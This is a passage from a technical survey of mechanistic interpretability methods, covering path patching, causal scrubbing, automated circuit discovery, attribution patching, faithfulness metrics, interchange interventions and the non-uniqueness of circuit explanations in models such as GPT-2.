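The position signal seems to be relative. When Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with those from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of "John", the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They also traced the signal one step back, to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching these heads with an altered position caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect, so the name signal probably comes from somewhere else.

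### Testing a whole set of paths

Wang and colleagues disrupted one connection at a time and checked whether the model's answer changed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the reverse test, in which a researcher disrupts all paths at once except those thought to account for a behaviour, and checks whether the output stays the same.

The listed paths receive a reference input and the rest receive an alternative input. Each path needs its own input, so when one part of the network feeds several later parts, the method makes a separate copy of it for each. In the two-layer example, this produces the four copies of x. The unlisted paths all receive the same alternative input, which keeps their combined signal closer to one the network could normally produce.

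To score a hypothesis, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the difference between the original output and the output after the disruption:

average unexplained effect = average of d(original output, output with only the listed paths intact)

The function d can be any measure of difference, such as KL divergence or the absolute change in loss, the error that training minimises. Dividing by the average effect of replacing the entire input gives a percentage:

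proportion explained = (1 − average unexplained effect / average total effect) × 100%

In the two-layer network with tripling, suppose a hypothesis lists every path except the one through both layers. Giving that path x = 2 raises the output from 12 to 18, so the unexplained effect is 6. The total effect is 12, so the hypothesis explains 50%. The figure is negative if patching the unlisted paths changes the output more than replacing the whole input does.

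### The textbook account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this score to test the standard explanation of induction heads. GPT-2 assigns a much higher probability to "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" than after "N" alone. In the simplest account, a previous-token head in an early layer marks the first "athan" as following "N". At the second "N", an induction head attends to the position with that mark and copies "athan".

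The researchers studied a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. They used its attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. The simple account implies that the induction heads' keys depend only on the previous-token head, while their queries and values depend only on the token at their own position and not on the output of any first-layer head. The researchers tested these claims on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts. They disrupted every path through the induction heads as a baseline.

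| Account of the two induction heads | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The simple account | 28.2% |
| Plus what first-layer heads add about the token at the same position | 48.6% |
| Plus matches of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Plus a tendency to repeat earlier words without a match | 73.5% |

The first addition accounts for several first-layer heads that partly attend to their own position and so give the induction heads a second copy of information about the current token. The second covers longer patterns, such as a repeated phrase, which are better evidence than a single repeated token.

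Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made the last addition to the account after examining individual words where it failed. One text mentioned the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". After the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicted "Folk" by induction. The disrupted model was worse at induction, so it did better on "Jazz". On other repeated words it tended to do worse, and they concluded that one of the heads also raises the score of words that have already appeared, whatever comes before them. The three-token account left unexplained an effect equal to 24% of the baseline on tokens where induction helps, and 54% on less common words that had occurred before.

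The low initial score doesn't refute the simple account of induction, because the test covered everything the two heads did across ordinary text, which included more than induction. The rise to 73.5% also calls for some caution, because a list of all the paths would score 100% by definition, and the researchers chose some additions after seeing where earlier versions failed. But each addition was a specific claim about the model, and the final account still left out many paths.

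### Replacing a number with another number

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also compared path patching with the noise used in causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. To find the heads that use the value of the first number, they disrupted each head in turn, either with noise or with activations from a prompt containing another number.

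Noise implicated more heads. Two of them, 5.6 and 6.1, may only detect that the text contains a number at all:

| Heads disrupted in GPT-2 small | Probability of a number after noise | Probability of a number after patching in another number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Patching in another number changes only the number's value, so it excludes heads that respond only to the presence of a number. The researchers note that nobody knows the true mechanism here, so the comparison can't prove which method is more accurate. The advantage comes from the choice of replacement rather than from separating paths, because they disrupted every path through a head together. Ordinary activation patching with the same pairs of prompts should have the same advantage.

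### False explanations with good scores

A perfect score shows that the listed paths are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the list is complete. Suppose a model's output follows the majority of five identical components. Although the model uses all five, a hypothesis that lists only three will have an unexplained effect of zero, because the other two can never change the result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would by default prefer the shorter list.

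Paths can also cancel out. If a layer computes −x and the residual stream carries x, the sum is zero. Disrupting either path alone changes the output, but giving both the same alternative input does not, so together they count as unimportant. That conclusion is reasonable for the inputs tested, but the layer might not cancel x on other inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore make no claims beyond the distribution they tested.

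Some measures also allow errors to cancel. Suppose that disrupting the unlisted paths raises the loss by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The average loss stays the same, so comparing only averages shows a perfect match. Averaging the absolute differences on each prompt instead gives an error of 1. Wang and colleagues compared averages when they tested their circuit, so their result has this weakness.

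Comparing averages can help exclude an irrelevant bias. For example, a model asked which of two animals is bigger may favour common words. Adding the same questions with "smaller" cancels out this bias, so the components responsible for it no longer appear important. However, averaging could also hide a real error in the explanation.

A test on a limited sample may also miss rare inputs on which an explanation fails badly. Path patching can reject a hypothesis, but proving one correct would require testing every possible input.

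### Automating the search

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). Wang and colleagues had to decide at each step which connections to test and which results were large enough to follow up. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated these decisions with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

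ACDC works backwards from the model's output. At each component, it replaces the signal on one incoming connection with the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change, usually by KL divergence. If the extra change is below a chosen threshold, it removes the connection. It then tests the next connection with all earlier removals still in place.

Conmy and colleagues tested their circuit-finding algorithm, ACDC, on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable on the Mary and John task, where it missed the negative name movers when it used logit difference and found them with KL divergence only at very low thresholds. Results also varied with the choice of metric and corrupted prompts,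 and in one case with the order in which the algorithm tested connections.

Redundancy is one reason why the order in which ACDC tests connections can matter. When either of two connections is enough for the behaviour, ACDC discards the one it tests first and keeps the other.

ACDC, like the method of Wang and colleagues, tests a connection together with all the routes that continue from it. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) instead isolates complete paths from input to output. Its method calculates how a change at the start of a path alters the next component's output, passes only that change to the component after it, and continues to the end of the path. On the Mary and John task, the search found 97.5% of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6% of its connections. On a benchmark where 0 is the best score, it scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small, level with the best method.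 For the larger Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.57, against 0.01 for the best method and 0.72 for a random choice. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search examined too few of the larger model's connections.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Even with automation, every intervention requires another run of the model. Attribution patching avoids this by using the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in an activation:

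estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) · gradient

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to the connections between components and called the method edge attribution patching. It estimates the effects of all connections using two forward passes and one backward pass.

The estimate is exact if everything after the patch is linear. In the two-layer example, f₁ squares A, so the estimate is off. The gradient of A² at A = 3 is 6, and patching f₀ adds 2 to A, so the estimated effect through f₁ is 12, while the true effect is 16. The method can also miss an effect entirely where the function is flat. If f₁ gave zero for any A below 4 and A − 4 above that, the gradient at A = 3 would be zero. The method would estimate no effect, although patching f₀ would raise A to 5 and the output of f₁ to 1.

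When an attention head already gives one word nearly all its attention, a small change in its query has almost no effect, but swapping the whole query could redirect it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (*AtP\**, 2024) found that attribution patching missed important components for this reason. It also missed some components whose effects along different routes nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 10 to a score by one route and subtracts 9 by another, for a true effect of 1. If the method overestimates the second effect by 10%, its estimate of the total falls to 0.1.

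Hanna and colleagues reduced the problem of flat regions by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Five points were enough in practice. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add a term for the curvature of the model's response. In the squaring example, that term is 4, which corrects the estimate from 12 to 16.

The errors in attribution patching are large enough to change conclusions. Zhang and Wang compared estimated and true effects for 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. On the Mary and John task, head 4.11 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Their correction moved it up to 12th. The correction usually reduced the error, but in one case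 the basic version raised it from 22% to 47%. Only a version that split the change into smaller steps reduced the error in that case, to 18%.

Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.27) between the effects estimated by attribution patching and the measured effects in a small model that completes code documentation. Yet across three tasks, attribution patching was better on average than ACDC at identifying connections in circuits that researchers had found by hand. Rough estimates can be good enough to rank connections even if they don't measure any of them accurately. The handmade circuits were imperfect, so agreement with them is limited evidence of success. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching first and then running ACDC on the connections that remain.

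A gradient score is best treated as a prediction of what an intervention would do. Kramár and colleagues rank components by this score and then patch the highest-ranked ones. This step rules out components that only seemed important, but it misses any that the gradient wrongly ranks near the bottom. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large any missed effects could be.

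### Larger models

Kramár and colleagues calculated that testing every neuron at every position by activation patching would take about 2.7 billion runs for a 1,024-token prompt on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used path patching on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In November 2025, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues used it on models of up to 7 billion in *APP*, by first discarding attention heads that seemed irrelevant to the task and then patching the rest.

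Their shortcut cut the computation by 60% to 93%. Averaged across four models, it recovered between 52% and 78% of the heads that full path patching found, depending on the task. Like Wang and colleagues, they considered only attention heads. They knew of no earlier path patching on the three larger models they tested.

The circuits also became less compact. On the Mary and John task, full path patching found 21 heads in GPT-2 small that preserved 97% of the logit difference, but 121 heads in Qwen2.5-7B that preserved only 61%. A better search might find a smaller or more accurate circuit, because each run took so much compute that Andersen and colleagues could try only a limited number of settings.

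Researchers were still using path patching in 2026, including on harder tasks. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching to score individual heads and path patching to measure what passes between pairs of them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes causal patching as too demanding for Llama-3.1-70B, so it applies path patching to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. One of the resulting circuits did better than the full model, which suggests that some heads outside it suppress the right answer, like the negative name movers.

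Other recent work concerns how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. In an example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the full GPT-2 model scored 0.12 on one prompt. Keeping only the circuit found on that prompt gave 0.07, but keeping only the circuit found on a different prompt for the same task gave −0.22, meaning the model favoured the wrong kind of answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid corrupted prompts and rank components by gradients that stay consistent across paraphrases. On the Mary and John task, the ten highest-ranked components all belonged to the known circuit. However, they tested the method only on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and a ranking from gradients still needs an intervention to confirm it.

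The largest tracing projects estimate connections between sparse autoencoder features instead of between heads. Zhang and Wang note that these projects also rely on attribution, and that the autoencoder adds another nonlinearity whose effect on the estimates they have not measured. More generally, they say researchers reserve direct interventions for a short list of components. For most connections in a large model, the available evidence is therefore an estimate of what path patching would show.

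## Testing a whole circuit, and why several can pass

Path patching can show that one head affects the answer through another. Showing that 26 heads together explain how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" requires more evidence. Even if every connection in the proposed circuit is real, it may omit relevant heads, include unnecessary ones, or misdescribe what the heads do. Researchers therefore also test whole circuits. These tests have exposed faults in well-known circuits, but a circuit that passes them may not be the only one that does.

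### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues measured what their circuit does by itself by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average. They took the averages over prompts with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". In ordinary prompts one name always repeats, so averages over those would still have helped with the task. Heads in the circuit kept their real outputs only at the token positions where they have a role in the explanation, and the researchers left the MLP layers in place.

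Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's performance is to the full model's. Let F(M) be the model's average logit difference and F(C) the circuit's. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, and either one is enough for a logit difference of 3. A researcher who had found only one of them would measure perfect faithfulness. The omission shows up when she removes that sub-circuit from both the explanation and the model, because the explanation then scores 0 and the model still scores 3. This is the idea behind completeness:

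incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here K is any set of heads from the circuit. In a complete circuit, the result is small for every K.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only a sample. The gap was small when they removed heads at random or a whole group, such as all the name movers. They then built K one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most. This search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. Removing some sets of heads therefore affects the circuit and the model very differently, for reasons that were unknown.

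Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. Removing one name mover has little effect while others can replace it, so Wang and colleagues looked for a set K whose removal would make each head's contribution visible:

minimality = |F(C without K and the head) − F(C without K)|

Every head scored at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because the researchers could choose K separately for each head to maximise its score.

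They also built a cruder circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it would be the better explanation. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the cruder circuit was much less complete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the one-head-at-a-time search.

### How the ablation changes the score

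Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher makes when ablating parts of a model to test a circuit. These include whether to ablate heads or connections, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They then retested the Mary and John circuit, varying these choices and how they calculated the score.

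| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that name the giver first | Higher than on prompts that name the recipient first |
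| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, so ablating connections at specific token positions comes closest to testing their claim. When the ablated values were replaced with averages, the median score was well over 100%. The circuit usually favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full GPT-2 does, so something outside the circuit must reduce this effect.

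The last row of the table concerns only how the percentage is calculated. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. A few prompts where the model's logit difference is near zero can dominate the second calculation. Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. An average near 87% therefore doesn't mean that the circuit works like the model on a typical prompt.

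Other choices change what the circuit has to do. Tracr compiles a known program into a small transformer, so researchers know in advance how the transformer works. One Tracr model calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only token positions. Positions are the same for every input, so patching in that connection's value from another input changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. But setting the value to zero removes the position information and breaks the model.

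Conmy and colleagues tested three algorithms that search for circuits by patching in activations from other inputs, but graded them against the circuit required under zero ablation. All three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues later graded them against the circuit required under the kind of ablation the algorithms used, and had all three search over connections. All three then scored perfectly.

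A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only together with the ablation used to compute it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts suits a claim about how GPT-2 chooses between two names once it is going to output a name. Replacing them with zeros better suits a claim that also covers how it knows that a name comes next. No such difference between claims can justify the choice between averaging percentages and dividing averages, so researchers should report whether their conclusion holds under both.

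### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests which parts belong in a circuit but not what they compute. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, introduced a test of both. The researcher writes the explanation as a small program, states which part of the network corresponds to each step, and makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is correct.

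Suppose a researcher uses scrubbing to test a claim about a network that receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is above 3. The researcher claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, the output combines the two results, and part C does nothing relevant.

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activation with its value on a random input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
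3. Replace B's activation with its value on another random input whose second number is above 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
4. Replace C's activation with its value on any random input.
5. Apply the same rule further back. If only the first number matters to A, take whatever else feeds into A from random inputs as well.
6. Compute the output, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average performance with the original network's.

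If A actually responds to the exact size of the first number, and the output depends on that size, step 2 will damage performance. Path patching would show only that A affects the output, which is true whichever account of A is correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues arrived at their version of path patching by dropping the requirement to explain each part.

Wang and colleagues had reasoned similarly about the S-inhibition heads. When they patched in these heads' outputs from a sentence with other names in the same positions, the logit difference fell, which ruled out the claim that the heads send only a position.

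Redwood Research applied scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The broadest claim was that three heads supply the answer. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Scrubbing under this claim preserved 93% of the performance, on a scale where 0% corresponds to shuffled labels. Adding claims about how the heads do these checks lowered the figure to 72%. A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, which give it more chances to fail, so the lower figure doesn't make the broad claim the better explanation. The most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

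Scrubbing can accept false explanations too. It cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, such as being the repeated name and being the final name in the standard prompts about Mary and John. An explanation may also pass because it omits a part of the model that works against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever that changes the score most, which would expose such omissions. The computation required is another obstacle, because the number of separate paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

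### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should not change the network's behaviour, whereas an interchange intervention makes a swap that should change the answer and checks whether the new answer is the one the explanation predicts. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this test for neural networks from 2021 onwards. It is based on causal abstraction, the idea that a simple algorithm describes a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

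One of their tasks presents four items. The answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are alike in whether their items match. An algorithm could record whether the first pair matches, record whether the second pair matches, and compare the two records. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher takes two inputs:

| Input | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer |
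|---|---|---|---|
| Base: red, red, blue, green | Yes | No | No |
| Source: red, blue, green, green | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with the first record from the source | No | No | Yes |

Both inputs have the answer "no", but the algorithm predicts "yes" when the base input receives the source's record for the first pair. The researcher runs the network on the source, copies the activations that supposedly hold this record into the run on the base, and checks the output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Guessing would score about 50% here if the two answers were equally common.

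Ordinary patching and path patching measure how much the output changes. An interchange intervention tests whether the output changes to a particular predicted answer, here one that neither input would produce without the swap. General damage to the network would rarely produce the predicted answers across thousands of pairs of inputs.

The network may not store a variable in a convenient set of neurons, so the researcher also needs an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher swaps those coordinates and translates back. DAS, the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, trains a map that amounts to a rotation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between network and algorithm under matched interventions does not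 settle where the network represents each variable.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the informal criteria into statistical tests and applies three strict ones to six circuits.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher. The tolerance allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
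- Independence: after the removal of the circuit, the rest of the model's scores have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are not impossibly strict. The Mary and John circuit failed all three, as did a circuit for completing dates with a later year. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed only minimality. A pass on equivalence or independence is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the test found no difference or relation in the data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one.

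The Mary and John circuit did much better against random circuits, proving significantly more faithful than ones containing 90% of the model's connections. This test is easy to pass in one respect, because a random circuit can fail by lacking a single essential connection, but the result rules out luck as an explanation of the original result. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the circuit's connections, and about 50% of those in the circuit that completes dates, with little effect on faithfulness.

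The effect of removing a circuit again depended on the type of ablation. When the replacement activations came from prompts with key words swapped, knocking out the entire model hurt performance on these two tasks less than knocking out the circuit alone. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation, so the damage from removing a circuit is not by itself a reliable measure of the circuit's quality.

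The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods instead of individual explanations. It covers four tasks and five models. One part scores methods for finding circuits by how well the circuits perform and how closely they match the full model. Methods that estimate effects from gradients or learn which connections to keep did best. The other part scores methods for locating an algorithm's variables with interchange interventions. DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. Shared tasks and scores make methods comparable, but they do so by fixing the choices that Miller and colleagues found influential.

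### Error bounds on intervention scores

Most circuit scores come from a limited sample of prompts, and researchers often check the result as it comes in and stop when it looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives error bounds that allow for this. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound on the error of an average is

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of tests and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.03. This holds only if the researcher fixed the 2,000 tests in advance. If she may look at any time and stop whenever she likes, the corresponding margin is 0.07. A method that also uses how much the scores vary reduced it to about 0.005 in Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2 small.

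Those experiments restored clean activations in five circuits for the Mary and John task. The circuits had 3 to 13 heads and recovered 0.959 to 0.972 of the clean behaviour. With the sharper method, about 100 to 120 tests were enough to establish that each circuit recovers at least 0.90. Three name movers alone recovered 0.964, because their clean outputs already contain the results of the earlier heads' work. The scores count any recovery above 100% as 1, so they cannot show the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found.

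The choice of intervention can matter more than the sampling error. Asiaee cut a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and compared the two versions while swapping some of the units' values between images. With one pruning method, the two versions agreed on 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and on 69% when the chance was 50%. A margin of error therefore applies only to the kind of intervention tested. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes the estimate of a score reliable but does not show whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

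### Thousands of explanations for one small network

That gap between estimating a score and finding the right explanation is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence rules out all but one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied it in networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

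A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and report whether either condition holds. Both methods give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps, so at most one of them can describe a given set of neurons.

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. First, they ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way to label its neurons with logic gates that fitted the activations. There were 535.8 labellings per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total. Second, they started from a candidate algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They tested only two algorithms by hand, and both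 fitted perfectly, with 159 placements between them, not counting placements that were narrower versions of others.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the researchers skipped the larger sub-networks.

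These counts may not carry over directly to language models. The XOR task has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that richer tasks allow fewer explanations. Many of the competing explanations also describe the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it in the network. Still, a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

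Work on pretrained language models suggests a milder version of the problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the neuron groups that a typical study would report, in models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

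Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about interchange interventions. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
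- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the argument is that the map can compute the algorithm itself. Every input produces a different activation, so the activation identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute the algorithm's variable from the activation and store the value in the coordinates that the researcher will swap. After the swap, the reverse map can compute the algorithm's new answer and output an activation that makes the network produce it. The interchange intervention then succeeds regardless of what the network does by itself.

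The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores numerical rounding. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could train one on a limited set of examples.

They therefore tried to train such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm for the Mary and John task had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These models don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had almost perfect accuracy from the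 start.

The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This contrast resembles the problem Hewitt and Liang found with large probes, where a flexible classifier could itself produce the accuracy that researchers had credited to the representation.

### How to narrow the choice

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. If language models store variables along straight directions, a linear map is flexible enough to find them and much less likely to produce a match that isn't in the model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers had found clear cases in small recurrent networks. This is reasonable support for starting with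 linear maps, but it is weaker than it sounds because most searches have used linear methods.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) considers a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and adds a neuron that records some other property of the input but affects nothing. A map can then use a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls number, like the diagonal direction in the example from Makelov and colleagues, and the irrelevant property will appear to control the verb. This can happen in real models without an added neuron, because they often contain directions that separate inputs by a property irrelevant to the task.

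Comparing against random networks takes little work and would have immediately exposed the flexible maps. If a map scores 100% on both a trained model and an untrained one, the score is not evidence about what training produced. The same control undermined automatic labels for features, and Makelov and colleagues used a version of it on their misleading direction. It works less well against a parasitic direction in a trained model, because an untrained copy may not contain anything similar.

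Another check is to test on new prompts. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, and its accuracy collapsed. A map that captured how the model represents order should have worked with any names. Such results can be harder to interpret for circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) kept 5% of GPT-2's connections, chosen with gradients, and measured faithfulness on several versions of the Mary and John task. A circuit found on prompts with two people scored 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three. But a circuit found on the three-person prompts scored even lower on them, at −0.85. The method may simply have found poor circuits at that size, so the drop isn't clear evidence of a failure to transfer.

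Preferring the smallest explanation does not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. They suggest stricter criteria that would require researchers to account for every part of the network, including the parts left out of the explanation. They also recommend checking an explanation against several kinds of evidence instead of maximising one score.

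Some researchers would accept more than one explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions, and few worry about which is true. Likewise, an engineer who wants to predict or control a model may need only an explanation that works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) develops a related idea by comparing families of circuits, so researchers don't have to pick one circuit to represent each network.

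This is a good answer if the explanations are equivalent, but that needs evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined how claims about circuits change when researchers make different but defensible choices in their analysis. It measured what the resulting circuits do and found that they were not interchangeable. A researcher who reported any one of them as the model's mechanism would be making a claim that another reasonable analysis contradicts.

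## Whether the ranking holds

The top two of the five tiers are interventions on a model's internals, but several different circuits can pass every interventional test of the same behaviour. The ranking can still hold, because a method can be better than the others without being conclusive. But the order needs a justification, and researchers disagree about whether causal evidence provides one.

### The case for interventions

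Millière and Buckner argue that interventions reveal more about how networks process information than benchmarks or probes do. They start from the philosophy of science, where a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what each does, and how they interact to produce a behaviour. Biologists build such explanations by altering one part at a time, for instance by removing a gene. A benchmark score is compatible with many mechanisms, including memorised answers. Millière and Buckner illustrate the weakness of probes by imagining someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word.

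On one account, three conditions must hold for a pattern of activations to represent a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence the model's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model must be capable of getting the feature wrong. A standard probe tests only the first condition. An intervention can test the second, and some interventions also bear on the third. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, as one would expect from a model that had misread the position.

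Millière and Buckner also question, as others have, whether probes and attention maps can disconfirm a false hypothesis. This is perhaps the best argument for the ranking. Suppose a head copies "Mary" but later layers ignore its output. Attention maps will still show that the head attends to the name, and a probe will still find the name in its output. Patching the head will leave the answer unchanged, which counts against the hypothesis that the head contributes to the answer, although patching could also have no effect because another head does the same job.

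Barez and colleagues likewise consider interventions stronger evidence for a mechanism than observation alone. Joshi and colleagues make this preference a rule by requiring evidence from the same rung of Pearl's ladder as the claim, or a higher one. They also want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used, and which other explanations would fit the results equally well.

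### An audit of 186 claims

The audit by Joshi and colleagues measured how often published wording breaks this rule. Each claim received one label for the rung of its method and another for the rung of its wording. The audit covered 185 claims, after excluding one that was purely conceptual.

| Distance between wording and method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One rung, such as patching described as finding "the circuit" | 76 | 41.1% |
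| Two rungs, such as a probe result described as what the model "encodes" | 23 | 12.4% |

Of the claims, 53.5% used wording that could imply more than the method supports (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). In 12 cases, the only problem was a conventional verb or the word "the". Counting those as acceptable lowers the figure to 47.0%. The problem was no worse in abstracts, where space is short, than in the rest of the papers.

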